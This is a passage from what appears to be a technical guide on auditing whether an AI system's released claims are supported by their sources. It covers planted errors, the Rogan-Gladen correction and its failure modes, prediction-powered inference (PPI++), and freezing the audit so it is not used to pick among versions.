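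A program can also compare the numbers in the claim with those in the source. It would catch an answer that reports a 35% rise in WNBA attendance when the source gives 48%. But it would wrongly flag the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album came out, since the source gives only his birth date and the release date. It would also miss a claim that attaches a correct number to the wrong group of patients. These programs are best used to find claims for people to read, and a claim that passes them still needs a grounding check.

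### Planting known errors

A random sample of A's released claims contains few ungrounded ones, about 15 in 675, so it gives only a rough idea of how many an outside verifier would miss. The auditor can create more ungrounded claims by taking claims that people have confirmed as grounded and changing a detail in each so that the source no longer supports it.

The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones. *Verifiable by Construction* classified the ways quotations fell short of supporting claims. Of the 401 shortfalls it counted for Claude Opus 5, 347 were details that the claim added, such as the 12 weeks. Another 40 overstated how strongly the source recommended something, 9 applied a finding to too broad a group, and 5 turned an association into a cause. If an auditor plants only changed numbers, which directly contradict the source, the verifier will probably seem better at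 finding added details than it is.

The planted errors also have to get past the production check. Suppose the auditor plants 500 errors and A's check accepts 100 of them. The auditor should measure the outside verifier's miss rate on those 100, because A's check would have stopped the other 400. The result is still an estimate, since planted errors that pass may differ from real ones that pass. The auditor can mix the same planted errors into the human readers' work to measure how many the readers miss.

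Planted errors can also reveal that the parts of a system aren't connected. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate didn't use the judge's output. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. A few planted errors sent through the whole system would have exposed the missing connection.

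### Correcting a verifier's count

An outside verifier can check every released claim, but some of its flags will be wrong. Suppose it catches 90% of ungrounded claims and wrongly flags 5% of grounded ones. It flags about 61 of A's 875 released claims (6.9%) and about 106 of B's 925 (11.4%). Both percentages overstate the true share of ungrounded claims, because most of A's flags and about 40% of B's are false.

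If the auditor knows the verifier's error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978 removes the excess. Let $u$ be the share of claims that are ungrounded, $c$ the share of ungrounded claims that the verifier catches, and $w$ the share of grounded claims that it wrongly flags. The flagged share is then

$$f = c\,u + w(1-u)$$

and solving for $u$ gives

$$u = \frac{f - w}{c - w}$$

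For A, this is (0.069 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which gives the true 2.3%. For B, it gives the true 7.6%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the judge does better than random guessing, so $c$ must be larger than $w$.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to LLM judges and gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates, which are estimated from a limited number of human labels. In one of its examples, getting an interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited machine verdicts.

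When most claims are grounded, a small error in the assumed false-flag rate changes the corrected figure a lot. If the verifier flagged 7% of A's grounded claims but the auditor assumed 5%, the corrected figure would be 4.6%, twice the true share. If it flagged 3%, the same assumption would give a corrected figure of about zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled examples of one kind in one of its catalogues, and three of that catalogue's four corrected rates were negative.

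It therefore helps to publish the raw figures alongside the corrected ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers had made the same criticism, and reports both raw and corrected rates. The judge identified 87.1% of the matches and wrongly reported a match in 3.2% of non-matching pairs. Correcting for those error rates lowers a raw share of 5% to about 2% but hardly changes a raw share of 20%.

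### When the correction fails

In the example so far, the verifier catches 90% of the ungrounded claims that A and B released. An auditor would more likely have measured that 90% on ordinary claims. The rate on released claims can be much lower, as in the earlier example of a judge from another company. The table compares a verifier that catches 90% of the released ungrounded claims with one that catches only 20%.

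| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Released claims that are ungrounded | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| Flagged, if the verifier catches 90% of them | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| Corrected, assuming 90% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| Flagged, if the verifier catches 20% of them | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| Corrected, still assuming 90% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

With the wrong catch rate, the auditor reports that 1.3% of the claims B released were ungrounded, when the real figure is 7.6%. Because the reported figure has been corrected, it looks more trustworthy than a raw count. Labelling additional ordinary claims would only make the wrong catch rate more precise.

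Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of right answers changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. The production check breaks that assumption, because the errors it lets through are harder to catch than the ones it stops.

The assumption can also fail between two systems that have no filter. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two small models. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as $J$, the share of right answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1 and random guessing gives 0. Mistral Large's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, too low to distinguish from guessing. In one biology comparison, applying the correction with the same error rates for both models ranked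 the wrong model first with high confidence.

In B's case, an auditor who knew the true 20% could put it into the formula and get 7.6% again. But the formula would then divide by 0.15 instead of 0.85, which magnifies chance variation in the flagged share. With 925 claims, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, even if the auditor knew both error rates exactly. The problem was worse for Zhang and colleagues, whose gate flagged nothing, so the correction could return only zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate was.

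The auditor can detect the problem with fairly little labeling by having people label 200 of B's released claims that the outside verifier accepted, without showing them its verdicts. If the verifier catches 90% of the ungrounded claims, those 200 should contain about two. If it catches 20%, they should contain about 13. The auditor could not detect this by reading only the claims the verifier flagged, because the errors it missed are all among the claims it accepted.

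### Combining human labels with machine verdicts

An auditor who labels released claims anyway may not need the Rogan-Gladen correction. Suppose the auditor measures the outside verifier's error rates on 200 grounded and 50 ungrounded claims that B released. Even if the verifier catches 90% of ungrounded claims, the corrected estimate for B has a margin of about 4 points. Labelling 250 random released claims without a verifier gives a margin of about 3.3 points. The auditor would also have to label about 660 random claims to find the 50 ungrounded ones. The correction therefore saves work mainly when someone reuses old error rates, but that is also when it is most likely to be wrong.

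*Prediction-powered inference* uses the verdicts differently. People label a random sample of the system's released claims, and the verifier checks both the sample and all the other released claims. In the version that Fiedler describes, called PPI++, the estimate is

$$\hat u = \bar y + \lambda\,(f_{\text{all}} - f_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of the sample that people found ungrounded. The two $f$ terms are the shares that the verifier flagged among the other claims and in the sample. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels.

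Suppose B has released 20,000 claims, and people label 400 of them and find 34 ungrounded, or 8.5%. The verifier flags 12.5% of the sample but 11.4% of the rest, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly more errors than the rest. With a $\lambda$ of 0.59, which is about the best value for this verifier, the estimate falls to 8.5 + 0.59 × (11.4 − 12.5), or about 7.9%.

If the verifier catches 90% of the ungrounded claims and has plenty of claims to check, this method needs about 340 human labels, instead of 675, to estimate B's share to within 2 points. If the verifier catches only 20%, the method needs about 655. The estimate still centres on 7.6%, because the human labels set its level and the verifier only adjusts for chance differences between the labelled sample and the rest of the claims. A bad verifier therefore mostly wastes the compute used to run it, whereas it can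 make a Rogan-Gladen estimate wrong.

Researchers disagree about which method is safer. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because prediction-powered inference (PPI) becomes biased if the labelled examples come from a different population. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed close to its stated accuracy, while Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates did not. He also reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than Rogan-Gladen for yes/no verdicts.

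PPI++ seems the better choice for auditing released claims. The auditor can draw the labelled sample at random from the same system's released claims, which avoids the problem that worries Lee and colleagues. However, the auditor has to label a new sample for each system, and another whenever that system changes substantially. If the auditor labels extra claims of one type, such as flagged ones, the calculation has to give them less weight. As before, the margin of error should come from resampling whole answers. Neither method can correct mistakes in the human labels.

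### Freezing the audit

The auditor should fix the model version, prompt, threshold, sampling method and labelling rules before looking at any results. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the auditor should rerun all the claims on one version.

The developer shouldn't use the audit to choose between versions of the system. If 20 versions are equally well grounded and the audit scores each to within 2 points on a separate sample, chance alone will make the version with the best score look about 1.9 points better than it is. The developer can use other labelled claims for day-to-day work and save the audit for the version that will go to users.

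Developers need to see the errors to fix them, so after each audit the auditor can give them the labelled claims and draw new ones for the next audit. The old claims make a useful development set, but a later score on them would partly reflect how well the developer had fixed those particular errors.

Dietz also recommends testing in advance what will happen if developers adopt the audit's verifier. The auditor can build a version of the system that filters its claims with that verifier, then have both the verifier and human readers score the filtered and unfiltered answers. If filtering raises the verifier's scores much more than the readers' scores, as it did with AutoARGUE for Crucible, the auditor knows roughly how far a developer could raise the score by copying the verifier.
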